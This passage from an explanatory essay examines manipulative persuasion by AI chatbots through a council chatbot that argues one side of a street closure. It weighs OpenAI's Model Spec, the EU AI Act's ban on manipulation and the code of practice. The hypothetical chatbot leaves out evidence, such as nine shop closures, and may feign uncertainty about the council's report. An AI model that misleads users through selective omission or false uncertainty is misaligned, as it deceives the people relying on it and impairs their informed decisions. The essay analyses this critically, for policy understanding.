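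The honesty rule clearly excludes feigned uncertainty. If the council's chatbot has the report but calls the effect on takings unclear, it isn't being truthful about its own uncertainty. The cafés are a harder case, since the chatbot's sentence about them is true. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) describes a rule that a model should approach questions objectively unless someone asks it to take a side. Leaving out the nine closures seems to conflict with that rule and with helping the resident understand her choice.

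On Mill Street, the council asked for a one-sided case, and the resident didn't know. Most of the rules in OpenAI's Model Spec are defaults that developers and users can change, so how well it protects the resident depends on whether a developer may ask for advocacy without telling the user. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes another passage relevant to persuading people for their own good. A model may raise consequences that a user has overlooked, but it should not treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec.

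### The European Union's ban

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act bans some manipulative uses of AI outright. The law firm Arthur Cox sets out the conditions in the European Commission's guidelines, all of which have to hold. The chatbot's answer about the shops might meet some of them:

1. *Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.* The council uses one, so this condition holds.
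2. *The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.* According to another law firm, Freshfields, deceptive techniques include presenting "false or misleading information" with the aim or effect of deceiving people and influencing their behaviour. The answer probably qualifies.
3. *The aim or effect is to materially distort behaviour.* The technique has to appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and so cause a decision they would not otherwise have made. It isn't enough for the resident to become more confident that the closure will work. If she votes for it in a consultation because of the answer, this condition might hold.
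4. *The result is significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it.* A vote in a consultation would be unlikely to qualify. A shopkeeper who signed a ten-year lease because of the answer and went bankrupt would have a stronger case.

An argument made only of true statements can fall under this ban because the guidelines cover misleading as well as false information. Suppose the patient reads about the eight successful trials, stops taking a medicine that works and becomes seriously ill. All four conditions could hold even though every sentence she read was accurate. If the same chatbot lied to sell her a harmless vitamin, the harm would probably be too small for the ban to apply. Whether the ban applies therefore depends more on harm than on whether each sentence is true.

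Information can count as deceptive because of its effect alone, so intent matters less than the phrase "purposefully manipulative" suggests. However, Freshfields reports that incidental manipulation may fall outside that category, which could exclude a chatbot that became one-sided because raters liked confident answers.

Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes the goal of the Act's ban on manipulative AI as protecting people's ability to make autonomous decisions. The ban is much narrower than that goal, because a person can lose some of that ability without suffering significant harm. It is especially hard to apply to politics, where a persuader might shift many people's views by a point or two without causing identifiable serious harm.

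### The code of practice

The Act also places duties on the developers of general-purpose models, and a code of practice gives them one way to show that they comply. The European Commission describes the code as voluntary, and the code's safety chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models. According to the research centre CSET, the chapter requires these companies to always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. If a risk is unacceptable, they must add safeguards and reassess it until it is acceptable.

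In some ways, the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) defines harmful manipulation more broadly than the ban does. It covers the strategic distortion of beliefs as well as behaviour, and lists persuasion and personalised targeting alongside deception, so it could include a campaign that used only true statements. But it concerns influence over large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions, so it would hardly apply to one resident using a council chatbot.

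The code and the ban also apply to different organisations. A developer that signs the code has to assess what its model could do when many people use it. The council, which gave the chatbot its one-sided instructions, has no duties under the code but could break the ban by using the system. Neither the code nor the ban gives the resident a right to see the evidence the chatbot left out.

### Advocacy, free speech and who judges balance

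A rule against one-sided argument would prohibit much that people consider legitimate. Barristers, charities and trade unions all leave out points that hurt their case, and their audiences expect it. A law that allowed this in leaflets but not through chatbots would mostly restrict small campaigns that can't afford staff to answer voters' questions. The AI Act avoids some of this problem because its preamble says that common and legitimate commercial practices, such as lawful advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation.

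Free speech is a stronger objection in politics than in medicine. Regulators already decide which claims a drug company may make, and they can check those claims against trial results. People disagree about both the facts of a street closure and which of those facts matter. The council's staff thought the ambulance figure would mislead residents, while an opponent might consider it the most important fact in the debate. An official with the power to punish misleading omissions could use it against the government's critics, and in this case the government also runs the chatbot.

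Private companies are not obviously better judges. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues for AI that more people can understand and help shape, but OpenAI writes the Spec and trains models to follow it. Requiring equal space for each side wouldn't solve the problem either, since in Weatherall and colleagues' simulations, balanced reporting often slowed policy makers' progress towards the truth.

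Some safeguards don't require anyone to decide what a balanced answer would be. Rules could require an operator to disclose which side its chatbot argues for and that the chatbot selects its evidence, which would remove the surprise that Breakey's fifth condition depends on. They could also require the operator to ensure that the chatbot answers truthfully when asked what it has left out. Advocates would still be free to argue, but people may ignore the notices or not think to ask.

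The council could go further by publishing its report and linking to a chatbot run by the traders' association. Both chatbots could then be as one-sided as their owners liked, and the traders would have a strong reason to tell residents about the nine shops that shut.
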